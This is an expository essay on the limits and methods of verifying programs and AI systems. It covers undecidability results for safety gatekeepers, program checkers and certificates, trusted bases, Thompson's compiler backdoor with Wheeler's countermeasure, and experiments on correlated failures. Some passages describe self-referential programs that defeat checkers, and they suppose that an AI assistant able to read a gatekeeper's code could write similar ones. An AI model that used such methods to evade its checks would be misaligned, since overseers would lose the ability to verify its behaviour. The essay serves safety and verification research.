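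Every program that breaks the rule "never open the safe" can have a certificate proving the violation, because the program opens the safe at some particular step. Certificates of compliance cannot cover every program that obeys the rule without also covering some that break it. The proof follows a construction in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). For any machine and input, one can write a program that simulates the machine on that input and opens the safe if the simulation halts. This program obeys the rule exactly when the machine runs forever. If every program that obeys the rule had a certificate of compliance and no other program did, someone could run the machine while searching for a certificate. Eventually either the machine would halt or the search would find a certificate showing that it never will. This would give a general method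 for deciding whether a machine halts, which Turing proved impossible.

For the other two rules, nobody can always confirm either compliance or a violation. Two published reports that agree so far may differ later, so nobody can confirm in general that a secret is secure. If one report stops while the other continues, the first may have ended or may only be slow, so nobody can always confirm a leak. Similarly, a thousand answered requests don't show that the next one will be answered, and no finite record shows that a request will wait forever.

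| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only within a fixed time limit | Yes | Yes, at a cost close to the time limit |

Pérez-Acle also proves a general version for rules about visible behaviour. Certificates can cover a category exactly when a finite record of events is enough to place a program in it, nothing the program does later can remove it from the category, and an algorithm can list the records that are enough. He advises specification writers to require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. This helps when the visible action is what people need, but often it isn't, since a robot can sign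 a statement that it will keep its distance and then fail to do so.

However many rules it has, a rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program will miss some safe ones. Pérez-Acle constructs a missed program for any such rulebook. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. There is therefore no certificate, the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The construction resembles the sentence in Gödel's proof that in effect asserts its own unprovability. A larger rulebook could certify this program, but it would miss another of the same kind. The missed program is longer than the rulebook's verifier by only a fixed amount, which was under 1,000 characters in a test on four simple certifiers.

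### The Goldbach program

A program can defeat a gatekeeper without referring to its own code. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through these numbers in order, looking for two primes that add up to each (2 + 2, 3 + 3, 3 + 5 and so on). If it ever reaches an even number with no such pair, it opens the safe.

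If the conjecture is false, the program will reach the smallest counterexample after a finite number of steps, and running it for that many steps proves the violation. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever and does no harm. To classify it correctly, a gatekeeper would have to know whether the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample. Pérez-Acle ran the program under time limits of up to a million steps, enough to check the even numbers up to about two million, and every test permitted it. The same tests could catch a misbehaving program, since a control program based on the false claim that every square is below one million opened the safe at step 1,001.

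Pérez-Acle slightly overstates the case in saying that no rulebook can certify the Goldbach program unless someone proves the conjecture. A rulebook could simply list the program as safe, and the entry would be correct if the conjecture is true. But nobody would have good reason to trust the entry until there was a proof, which could then serve as the certificate. A gatekeeper can also act without a proof, by refusing the program or by running it and blocking the operation that opens the safe.

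### What a time limit changes

A related limit applies to real computers, which have finite memory and usually run programs under time limits. If the rule is "do not open the safe within the first *T* steps", a gatekeeper can classify any program by running it for *T* steps in isolation, but Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right cannot be much faster in the worst case.

For any checker *D*, the proof constructs a program that runs *D* on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what *D* predicted. It opens the safe if *D* answers "permitted" and does nothing if *D* answers "forbidden". If *D* finishes well before *T*, the program has time left to make the answer wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly *T* steps on this program, up to a constant factor on a standard model of a computer. The program is short, because its length grows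 only with the number of digits in *T*. A checker that is faster on every program must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

Limiting a machine to finite memory makes the problem solvable in principle, but this helps little in practice. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states, so after 2^*m* steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat itself. Running it for that long would settle whether it will ever open the safe, but even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle also shows that a checker which is always right about programs with *m* bits of memory itself needs nearly *m* bits or more. A machine therefore can't reserve a small part of its memory for a checker that is always right about every program that might occupy the rest.

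### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

All these results assume that the gatekeeper must classify every program correctly. Its task is easier if it may refuse some harmless programs. Let *P* be the set of programs that obey the rule and *O* the smaller set that the gatekeeper must admit. The gatekeeper then has to admit exactly the programs in some set *A* with *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can do this and always reach a verdict exactly when a program can decide membership in some such *A*. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting indefinitely, it is enough that a program can eventually confirm each member of *A*.

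The simplest example is a list of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. All of them obey all three rules, and a gatekeeper can recognise them from their text. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier applies the same principle on a more useful scale, admitting extension programs that it can prove safe and rejecting the rest, including some harmless ones. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with its own proof, so the gatekeeper only has to check it. A runtime monitor intercepts a forbidden operation when the program attempts it, rather than predicting it, but the program then no longer runs as written.

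How many safe programs are rejected depends on how crude the list is. Pérez-Acle examined every model of a certain simple kind with three to five states, and admitted only those that contained no forbidden operation anywhere. This rule never admitted an unsafe model, but it admitted only 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states and 47.3 percent of those with five. Whether it is acceptable to reject so many safe programs depends on which programs people need, which is a matter for validation.

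### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises in programs not designed to cause it. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 percent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2 percent of those with 24. That share fell to 2.9 percent with 16 steps and 0.2 percent with 32. A test of 64 steps missed two programs in the whole sample, and a test of 128 steps missed none.

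For the rule about secrets, longer tests did not eliminate wrongful rejections. Tests of 64 steps or more still rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of the compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. In the cases that Pérez-Acle analysed, the program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

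The results changed when he wrote programs to defeat particular checkers. He tested each of eight checkers at eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps, against a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. The checker that simulated the program for the whole time limit was right every time. The other seven were always wrong, including one that simulated for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

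The random sample suggests, as Pérez-Acle concludes, that the obstruction is rare unless someone looks for it. But his error counts exclude programs whose behaviour his methods could not determine, and a time-limited test may fail on some of those. Random strings of instructions are also weak evidence about the programs an AI assistant would write. An assistant that can read the gatekeeper's code might write programs closer to the hostile ones, even if nobody intended it to.

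### A claim that general AI is unverifiable

Gumbau Mezquita argues in a preprint that no artificial general intelligence can be certifiably safe if it is fully general, meaning that it can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 article, likewise argues from Gödel's and Turing's results that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

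Some properties of a program can be proved even if the program can carry out any computation. For example, no procedure can predict for every input whether an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, will halt. But if the interpreter has no instruction that opens a safe, and the programs it simulates cannot act outside the simulation, a person can prove from its text that it never opens the safe. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out a method that decides such properties for every program.

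Gumbau Mezquita partly allows for this by accepting that someone could certify a fixed, finite system at one moment. He mainly claims that no certificate can carry over to the system after it modifies itself. He proves, under certain conditions, that no program can decide for every system whether a modification will change its safety status. He then infers that, even when a system is already known to be safe, no program can decide whether it will still be safe after a modification.

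The inference fails in the preprint's own example, where "safe" means that a program gives an answer on every input, and the modification turns any program into one that answers on input 0 at most. The modified program is never safe, so a checker that always prints "no" predicts the outcome correctly. The theorem holds in this example only because no one can decide in general whether the original program was safe, and the inference assumes that we already know whether it was. The prediction is undecidable for some other modifications, but that doesn't support a claim about all the modifications the theorem covers.

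Gumbau Mezquita goes further in the preprint's abstract, saying that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certificates. But suppose the delivery robot may rewrite its route planner any number of times, while every motor command passes through a fixed routine that blocks moves to within 5 metres of a detected person. If the robot cannot alter that routine, engineers can prove once that it will never issue such a command, even if its behaviour keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita notes that restricting the permitted modifications can make his theorem inapplicable to a system, though it also reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement.

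He also argues that supervision by a second AI leads to a regress, because any adequate supervisor would have to be as expressive as the system it supervises, and equally impossible to certify. He overlooks certificates, which let a simple program that always stops check a proof about a much more powerful one. His result that a system can evade every bounded verification scheme covers only schemes that judge a system by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs. A checker that reads the code can establish facts about inputs it never tries, as with the interpreter.

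### Building from parts already proved safe

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) had earlier offered a more constructive response to Rice's theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system meets a specification, but argue that nobody needs to build an arbitrary system. Engineers can start with a finite set of components that have the desired property and use only operations that preserve it. Every system they build this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

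Their example is an ordinary neural network. Each layer performs a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers always halts. If the input has *L* bits, a checker could run the network on all 2^*L* possible inputs and pass each output to a "judge function" that returns true or false. This makes verification possible in principle, but far too slow for inputs such as camera images. They therefore suggest a filter that runs the judge function on each output and replaces any rejected output with an approved one, such as a command to stop. The filter works for any model that always halts, without anyone having to predict what the model will do.

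An agent that runs a model in a loop may never halt, even if each pass through the model does. In an earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They added that halting makes the agent's alignment decidable but does not guarantee that the agent is aligned.

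Requiring programs to halt also solves less of the problem than the 2025 title suggests. Pérez-Acle gives a class of programs that halt on every input, yet no general checker works on all of them. On input *n*, such a program runs some machine for *n* steps and prints 1 if the machine has halted by then, or 0 if it hasn't. It prints 0 on every input exactly when the machine never halts. The exhaustive check that Melo and colleagues describe avoids this problem because its inputs have a fixed length, so their number is finite.

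The other condition is that the operations preserve the property. Stacking layers preserves halting, but many safety properties can be lost when parts are combined. Suppose one steering program avoids a pedestrian by going left and another by going right. Each is safe alone, but a robot that averages their commands drives straight at the pedestrian. Designers therefore have to prove that the parts are safe and that each way of combining them preserves safety.

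Gumbau Mezquita objects to this approach with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can list every logical statement that holds in all finite structures. So even if an engineer can check any one finite machine, no general method can certify safety across all finite machines. This is true, but a manufacturer needs the guarantee only for the machines it builds. The objection matters when a machine is allowed to turn itself into any other machine, which designers can prohibit.

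### Why the theorems do not settle validation

Both sides of this dispute assume that someone has already written the right specification. Pérez-Acle notes that his forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge function is the main practical difficulty. If the judge function were the delivery robot's 5-metre rule, their filter would still let the robot pass close to people its detector misses.

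A device that solved the halting problem, if one could exist, could verify the robot's program against the 5-metre rule for every possible sequence of camera images, but it would not help with this because it would have no information about who was on the pavement. Undecidability also doesn't prevent an engineer from finding the fault by standing in front of the robot with an umbrella. The theorems don't address whether 5 metres is the distance people need.

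These limits do affect validation when it depends on a claim about everything a program will ever do. Residents might agree to accept the robot as long as it never enters a playground. Their agreement could settle what the rule should be, but someone would still have to verify that the robot's program obeys it, and for some programs nobody may be able to find a proof.

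## Where programs do check their own work

Even when nobody can prove a program correct on every input, it may be easy to check a single answer it gives. Computer scientists have built theory and working software on this difference. Their work provides the best cases for self-checking, all of which are cases of verification.

### Why checking can be easier than computing

A child who has worked out that 52 − 17 = 35 can check the answer by seeing whether 35 + 17 = 52. Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, treat checking the result as the central idea of the field. For harder problems, checking an answer can take much less work than finding one. Suppose a program has to set 100 switches on or off so that a long list of conditions all hold. There are about 10³⁰ possible settings, and even a clever program may have to try a great many of them, but checking any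 one setting takes only one pass through the list.

*Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms* (Gyurova, 2015) compares the running times of programs and their checkers on problems of practical size. The checker was about 35 times faster than the program for sorting, 10,000 times faster for systems of linear equations, and a million times faster for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints.

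The advantage may hold for only one of the two possible answers. If the program reports that no setting of the switches works, there is no setting to try. The program can supply a proof instead, but the proof may be extremely long. Gyurova left such answers out of her system because producing or checking the proof often takes longer than solving the original problem.

### The two guarantees of a program checker

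Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory of checking that Manuel Blum had begun to publish in 1988. Let *f* be the function that people want to compute, *P* a program that is supposed to compute it, and *x* an input. The checker can make random choices and can run *P* on any inputs it likes. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's original definition, which requires two guarantees:

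- If *P* is right on every input, the checker accepts its answer on *x* with high probability.
- If *P*'s answer on *x* is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

The user chooses a number *k*, and the chance of breaking either guarantee is at most 1 in 2^*k*. If *P* is right on *x* but wrong on some other input, the definition allows the checker to accept or reject. An acceptance is therefore evidence only for *P*'s answer on *x*, and the program may still contain errors.

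Kompella and Adleman's checker shows why it helps a checker to run the program it is testing. It checks modular exponentiation, used in RSA encryption, which raises a number to a power and keeps the remainder after division by some *m*. The checker uses the rule that *a*^*b* × *a*^*f* = *a*^(*b*+*f*). Suppose the program outputs 4 for 3⁵ with *m* = 7, where the right answer is 5. The checker picks a random *f*, say 2, and runs the program for 3² and 3⁷. If the program correctly outputs 2 and 3, the checker multiplies 4 by 2 and gets a remainder of 1 instead of 3, so at least one of the program's answers must be wrong.

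This comparison would not catch every faulty program, because it tests only whether the program's outputs are consistent with each other. A program that always outputs 1, for example, satisfies the rule because 1 × 1 = 1. The checker therefore computes a few easy cases itself, such as *a*¹ = *a*, and uses them to test the program on larger and larger exponents. It relies on the rule only after these tests indicate that the program is right on most exponents.

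Blum also required the checker to be fast. Kompella and Adleman point out that without this requirement, every computable problem would have a trivial checker, which runs a correct program and compares the answers. Anyone with a program known to be correct would not need *P*, and a copy of *P* would repeat its mistakes. The checker's running time, not counting its calls to *P*, must therefore grow more slowly than that of any program for the problem. When the speed of the best possible program is unknown, researchers compare the checker with the fastest known program.

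Rubinfeld (1996) explains in *Designing Checkers for Programs that Run in Parallel* that limiting the checker's time forces it to be "quantifiably 'different'" from any program for the function. A checker that fast cannot recompute the answer by itself. In *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking*, Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues (2007) later found checkers for a wide class of problems, with provably lower circuit depth than even the optimal program. Circuit depth is roughly the number of steps that remain when as much of the work as possible is done in parallel.

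The condition rules out a checker that is a disguised copy of the program, but their errors may still be related. A programmer who writes both may misread the problem the same way each time. The program and the checker may also call the same faulty arithmetic routine.

Mori and Itoh's *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* explicitly states another assumption, that the program's answer depends only on the current input. A program that recorded the checker's earlier inputs could adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. Under widely held assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, some functions have no checker.

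A program that is right on most inputs can sometimes be used to correct its own mistakes. In the exponentiation example, a second program could divide the answers for *a*^(*b*+*f*) by those for *a*^*f*, for several random values of *f*, and keep the most common result. This works only where such a division is possible and errors are rare. Mori and Itoh prove that some problems have a checker but no corrector of this general kind, assuming, as cryptographers generally believe, that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

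### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

An older test, published in 1977 by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks a proposed product of two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) without calling the program. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the standard method takes about a billion multiplications, 1,000 for each of the million entries in the product. Freivalds's test takes much less computation.

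Let *A* and *B* be the two matrices and *C* the proposed product. The checker chooses a random column *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and then multiplies *C* by *r*. If *C* is correct, *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) notes that the test consists of three multiplications of a matrix by a column. Each takes about a million multiplications of numbers, so the whole test takes about three million.

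A wrong product passes at most half the time. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) gives a short proof, restated here. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a non-zero entry, say in row *j* and column *k*. Changing the *k*th entry of *r* from 0 to 1, with the others fixed, changes the *j*th entry of *Dr* by that non-zero amount. The *j*th entry of *Dr* therefore cannot be zero in both cases, so at least one of the two equally likely choices exposes the error.

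The bound holds for every wrong product, including one with a single wrong entry out of a million. If twenty tests each use a new random column, the probability that they all miss the error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The twenty tests take about 60 million multiplications, 6 percent of the number needed to compute the product again.

Choosing the entries of *r* from a larger range makes each test less likely to miss a wrong matrix. *Explicit $H_3$ relation in the diagrammatic Hecke category* (2026), a mathematics paper that depends on a long computation, includes an optional version for readers without powerful computers. In that version, a single test has at most a 1 in 2³² chance (about one in four billion) of missing a wrong matrix.

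The random column has to be unpredictable. If whoever produces *C* knows *r* in advance, they can change *C* without changing *Cr*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the test to a product proposed by a language model, and the checker draws *r* only after the model's answer is final. Fixed checks have a similar weakness even when nobody is trying to cheat. The 2017 paper shows that an earlier method, which compares fixed checksums of rows and columns, always misses infinitely many patterns of error.

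The saving also disappears for some closely related problems. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on verifying computations that a language model's owner outsources to another machine, points out that when a matrix is multiplied by a single column, checking the result with Freivalds' test takes about as long as computing it.

### Certificates for each run

A program can make its checker's job easier by supplying extra evidence with each answer. Namjoshi and Zuck call this self-certification and the evidence a *certificate*. A separate program, called a *validator*, checks the certificate. The term "self-certification" is also used in a different sense, for a machine checking that it is still within its certified limits.

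Sorting is a good example because people often specify it incompletely. If the input is 1, 5, 2, the output should be 1, 2, 5. Gyurova observes that most programmers first think to check that the output is in order, and rarely think to check that it contains the same numbers as the input. A checker that tested only the order would accept 1, 2, 4. One that also required every output number to appear in the input would still accept 1, 2, 2. In her tests on unreliable hardware, most sorting errors produced output that was not a rearrangement of the input.

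Checking for a rearrangement directly is about as hard as sorting, according to Namjoshi and Zuck. They therefore have the sorting program record where each output number came from. For the output 1, 2, 5, the certificate is 1, 3, 2, because the numbers came from the first, third and second positions of the input. The validator then confirms that:

- no output number is smaller than the one before it;
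- every position in the certificate exists in the input and holds the right number;
- no position appears twice.

The validator rejects the wrong output 1, 2, 2 because the input has only one 2, in the third position. A certificate for this output would have to use that position twice or point to a position that holds a different number. The validator makes one pass to check the order and another to check the certificate, marking each position used, so its running time is proportional to the length of the list.

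The key property of a validator is *soundness*. A validator is sound if it accepts an output only when that output meets the specification for the given input, whatever certificate it receives. Namjoshi and Zuck used a proof assistant, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks the steps, to prove that their sorting validator is sound. Nobody has to verify the sorting program itself, and the same validator works for any sorting program that supplies such certificates.

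Certificates can save a lot of human effort. Namjoshi and Zuck compare two ways of checking a 1,000-line part of a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Proving that the part was always correct took one expert more than a year and about 10,000 lines of proof. Making it produce certificates took one person three weeks and 200 additional lines. But unlike the proof, which covers every future run, the certificates cover only the runs that happen. If the validator rejects an answer, a person or program still has to find another one. That delay may be minor for a programmer, but it would be more serious for a moving vehicle, the setting of a proposal called certified control.

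Namjoshi and Zuck find it unsatisfactory to judge a checker, as Blum does, against the running time of a particular algorithm. They prefer to ask whether producing and validating a certificate is simpler than checking the answer against the specification directly. This test suits sorting well, but it drops the speed requirement that forced Blum's checkers to work differently from the program. Their approach has to rely on the proof of soundness to protect against errors instead.

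The limits of certification are unclear. In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, Micali showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, every computation has a short certificate of correctness. False certificates exist in his scheme, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computing. Certifying programs that run indefinitely, such as control programs and operating systems, is still an open problem, according to Namjoshi and Zuck.

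### An error in a checker, and the trusted base

LEDA, a library of programs for problems about networks and geometry, was one of the first large collections to include checkers. One of its programs tests whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt report in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* that it contained an error which people discovered only after years of intensive use. A certifying version can supply a drawing when the answer is yes. When the answer is no, it can point to one of two small forbidden patterns in the network, because a theorem by Kazimierz Kuratowski shows that every network that can't be drawn this way contains at least one of them.

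Checkers can contain errors too. LEDA also has a program that computes the maximum flow through a network, such as the most water that pipes can carry from one point to another. LEDA's *Checking the Result of Maximum Flow Algorithms* describes the checking functions as less complicated and less error-prone than the computation. Guo, Mukhopadhyay and Cukic (2004), in *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?*, examined several of LEDA's checkers with formal methods and found a logical error in one for maximum flow. A handful of case studies is too few to estimate how common such errors are, but the error shows that even a short checker written by experts and in commercial use can be wrong. The study also supports keeping checkers short, because their size makes this kind of examination practical.

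Such an error matters because a check relies on its checker, which is therefore part of the trusted base. To find out what else belongs there, we can suppose that a part is faulty and ask whether the check could then accept a wrong answer. In the sorting example, the sorting program is outside the trusted base, because a sound validator would reject its mistakes. The following parts are inside:

- the definition of a correctly sorted list;
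- the validator's code, and the proof assistant that checked its soundness;
- the compiler that translated the validator, and the machine that runs it;
- the connection that delivers the original input to the validator, since a validator that receives an altered list will check the wrong one.

Engineers can leave even the processor that runs the main program out of the trusted base. Gyurova's system runs the main program on processors pushed beyond their specified speed, which sometimes make mistakes. The checker runs on a separate, reliable machine, and when it rejects an answer, the system recomputes it reliably. Gyurova also built a tool that automatically proves checkers sound, but only for inputs up to a limited size.

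Some trusted base always remains. Namjoshi and Zuck find it hard to imagine a core that is fully trustworthy and can also perform every check, and they note that theorem-proving tools have bugs. They suggest checking the same certificate with several different tools.

### Theorem provers that verify theorem provers

Many trusted bases include a proof assistant, so the developers of proof assistants have tried to verify them too. HOL Light, a proof assistant by the computer scientist John Harrison, has a core of about 400 lines that applies the rules of logic. Every theorem must pass through this core, so mistakes in the much larger programs that search for proofs should not produce a false theorem.

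In 2006 Harrison used HOL Light to verify a mathematical description of its own core. Gödel's second theorem prevented him from using HOL Light's logic to prove that logic consistent, so he proved two related results. Without additional assumptions, he proved that the logic is consistent if the axiom that an infinite set exists is removed. He then added an axiom providing a larger supply of sets and proved that the full logic is consistent. The proofs can reveal mistakes in how the core applies its rules, such as confusing two variables that have the same name. But the added axiom remains in the trusted base, and Harrison's description did not include the rules for introducing new definitions. He also verified a description of the code rather than the running program, so the compiler and the machine remained in the trusted base.

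The American computer scientist Jared Davis took a different approach with Milawa, a prover he completed in 2009. It starts with a simple proof checker that accepts only very small steps and is short enough for people to read. Davis used this checker to verify a more capable one that accepts larger steps, then used the second to verify a third, and so on. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because each verification only has to show that everything the new checker accepts already has a proof under the original rules, not that it is true. Someone who trusts those rules can trust the last checker as much as the first. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used a separate prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa is sound down to the machine code that runs it.

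Myreen and other researchers presented Candle in 2022. It is a version of HOL Light written in a language with a verified compiler. Its developers proved in HOL4 that any theorem Candle's machine code prints follows from the rules of the logic. Users therefore don't have to trust an ordinary compiler or most of Candle's own code. They still have to trust HOL4, the formal description of the logic, the model of the processor and the hardware. HOL4 and HOL Light use essentially the same logic, so an error in that logic would affect both.

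Even a perfect prover would accept a proof that a program meets an incomplete specification, such as one that requires a sorting program's output only to be in order.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a particularly awkward part of the trusted base, the compiler. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an existing copy of the compiler to translate its source code.

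Thompson explained how an attacker could use this. The attacker first changes the compiler so that it inserts a secret entrance whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. A second change makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates a compiler. The attacker translates the altered source code once, then restores the original. Anyone who reads the source code of the compiler or the password program will find nothing wrong. But the translated compiler still contains both changes and will insert them into every new copy it makes, even from clean source code. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect people from an untrustworthy compiler.

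David A. Wheeler, an American computer security researcher, developed an answer in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It requires a second compiler that does not contain the same attack. Let *S* be the clean source code and *X* the suspect copy of the compiler, which should be the result of translating *S* with itself. The method has three steps:

1. Translate *S* with the second compiler, which produces a new compiler *Y*.
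2. Translate *S* again with *Y*, which produces *Z*.
3. Compare *Z* with *X*, bit by bit.

*Y* will usually contain different instructions from *X*, because different compilers produced them. But both should behave as *S* describes, so they should produce identical output when they translate *S*. If *X* contains Thompson's attack and *Y* does not, *Z* will differ from *X*. Wheeler used the method to confirm that a copy of GCC, a widely used compiler, matched its source code, and to detect an attack planted in another compiler.

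The second compiler can be slow and may even contain errors, as long as it translates *S* correctly and does not carry a matching attack. A difference between *X* and *Z* may have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that writes the current date into its output. If *X* and *Z* match, the suspect copy corresponds to its source code. People still have to read the source code to find out whether it does what they want, but Wheeler's method makes that reading useful again after Thompson's attack had made it unreliable.

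### What the successes have in common

In all these cases, the standard of correctness is exact and comes from outside the program. Mathematics defines a matrix product, and people chose the rules of HOL Light's logic before any prover applied them. The check also uses a different method from the program. Freivalds' test never computes the product, the sorting validator never sorts, and Wheeler's comparison depends on a compiler with a different history. The part of the check that decides whether a result is correct is usually small, although Wheeler's second compiler need not be.

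These conditions are much harder to meet for the delivery robot's person detector. Namjoshi and Zuck ask how anyone could certify a machine-learning model when the specification of its task is imprecise or incomplete, and they leave the question open. If the detector reports a person, it can at least mark where in the image it found one, so that a second program or a human can look there. If it reports an empty pavement, a certificate would have to show that no part of the image contains a person, and a small validator could not check that without the exact definition of a person that the detector's developers lacked.

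## Experiments on whether separate checkers fail together

No small validator can confirm that a pavement is empty, so the makers of a person detector usually look for a second check from another program, team or company. This check helps only when it is right and the detector is wrong. Since the 1980s researchers have measured how often that happens, mostly by having several programmers each write a version of the same program and recording which inputs each version gets wrong.

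### Independence on an organisation chart

The engineering association IEEE (2025) publishes IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation. As Ghanem summarises it, a check counts as independent if it is independent of the developer in three ways. *Technical* independence means the checkers work out the problem for themselves and did not help build the system. *Managerial* independence means a separate organisation chooses what to check and how. *Financial* independence means the developer does not control the budget.

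These rules protect checkers from pressure. A chapter from the National Academies describes independence as a team's freedom "to operate without interference or restraint", and warns that deadlines and tight budgets push managers to cut outside checking. Jabatan Digital Negara's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide, requires independence "both in reality and perceptions". Outsiders may also notice problems the original team missed. NASA says that problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station emerged well into operations, although its best engineers had worked on both, and that new tools and perspectives tend to uncover such problems.

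Even an inspector under no pressure can overlook what the developer overlooked. Statistical independence is a separate property. Two checkers have it if learning that one failed on a case does not change the chance that the other failed on it too. Ghanem points out that two organisations can satisfy all three of IEEE's conditions while using the same AI model.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

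In the 1970s the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority's answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

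Knight and Leveson reported the first large test of the assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave the same specification to students at two universities and received 27 programs, nine from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, evaluate fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the project with each other.

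A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 values in each output with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Any difference counted as a failure. They estimated that a million such inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use.

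Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs each failed on all 71.

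About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. One was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. That fault made programs fail together on only eight inputs, so programs that share a mistake may still rarely fail on the same input.

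### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) objected. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote them as calling the work a "casual programming process". The students in the experiment had written the programs alone, for a class, without a prescribed method. The critics conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered the experiment. They also cited different results from their own experiments, including one in which they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed from six programs before acceptance.

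Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, compared with 27 percent in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they acknowledged that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. They also rejected the number of identical faults as a measure, because a voter compares outputs and many of their programs had failed together through faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined these faults in detail. The six-program UCLA study had not tested statistically whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

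This account comes from one side of a bitter argument, but its main point is convincing. A later project led by NASA, which produced *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities. According to the reply, the project reached the same conclusion, and one of the critics had taken part in it. The reply does not rule out that a stricter process would make a difference, since nobody had run a controlled comparison. The argument continued, and *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still described the correlation of faults as a "debatable topic". Lyu had been among the original critics.

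Voting still removed most of the failures in the experiment. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about one per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate more than thirtyfold.

### How a flaw gets past both

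Two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), had already published a model that could explain this result. They assumed that some inputs are harder than others for everyone, so programmers who work separately still tend to fail on the same inputs. Ghanem applies the model to a builder, which may produce a flaw, and a checker, which may miss it.

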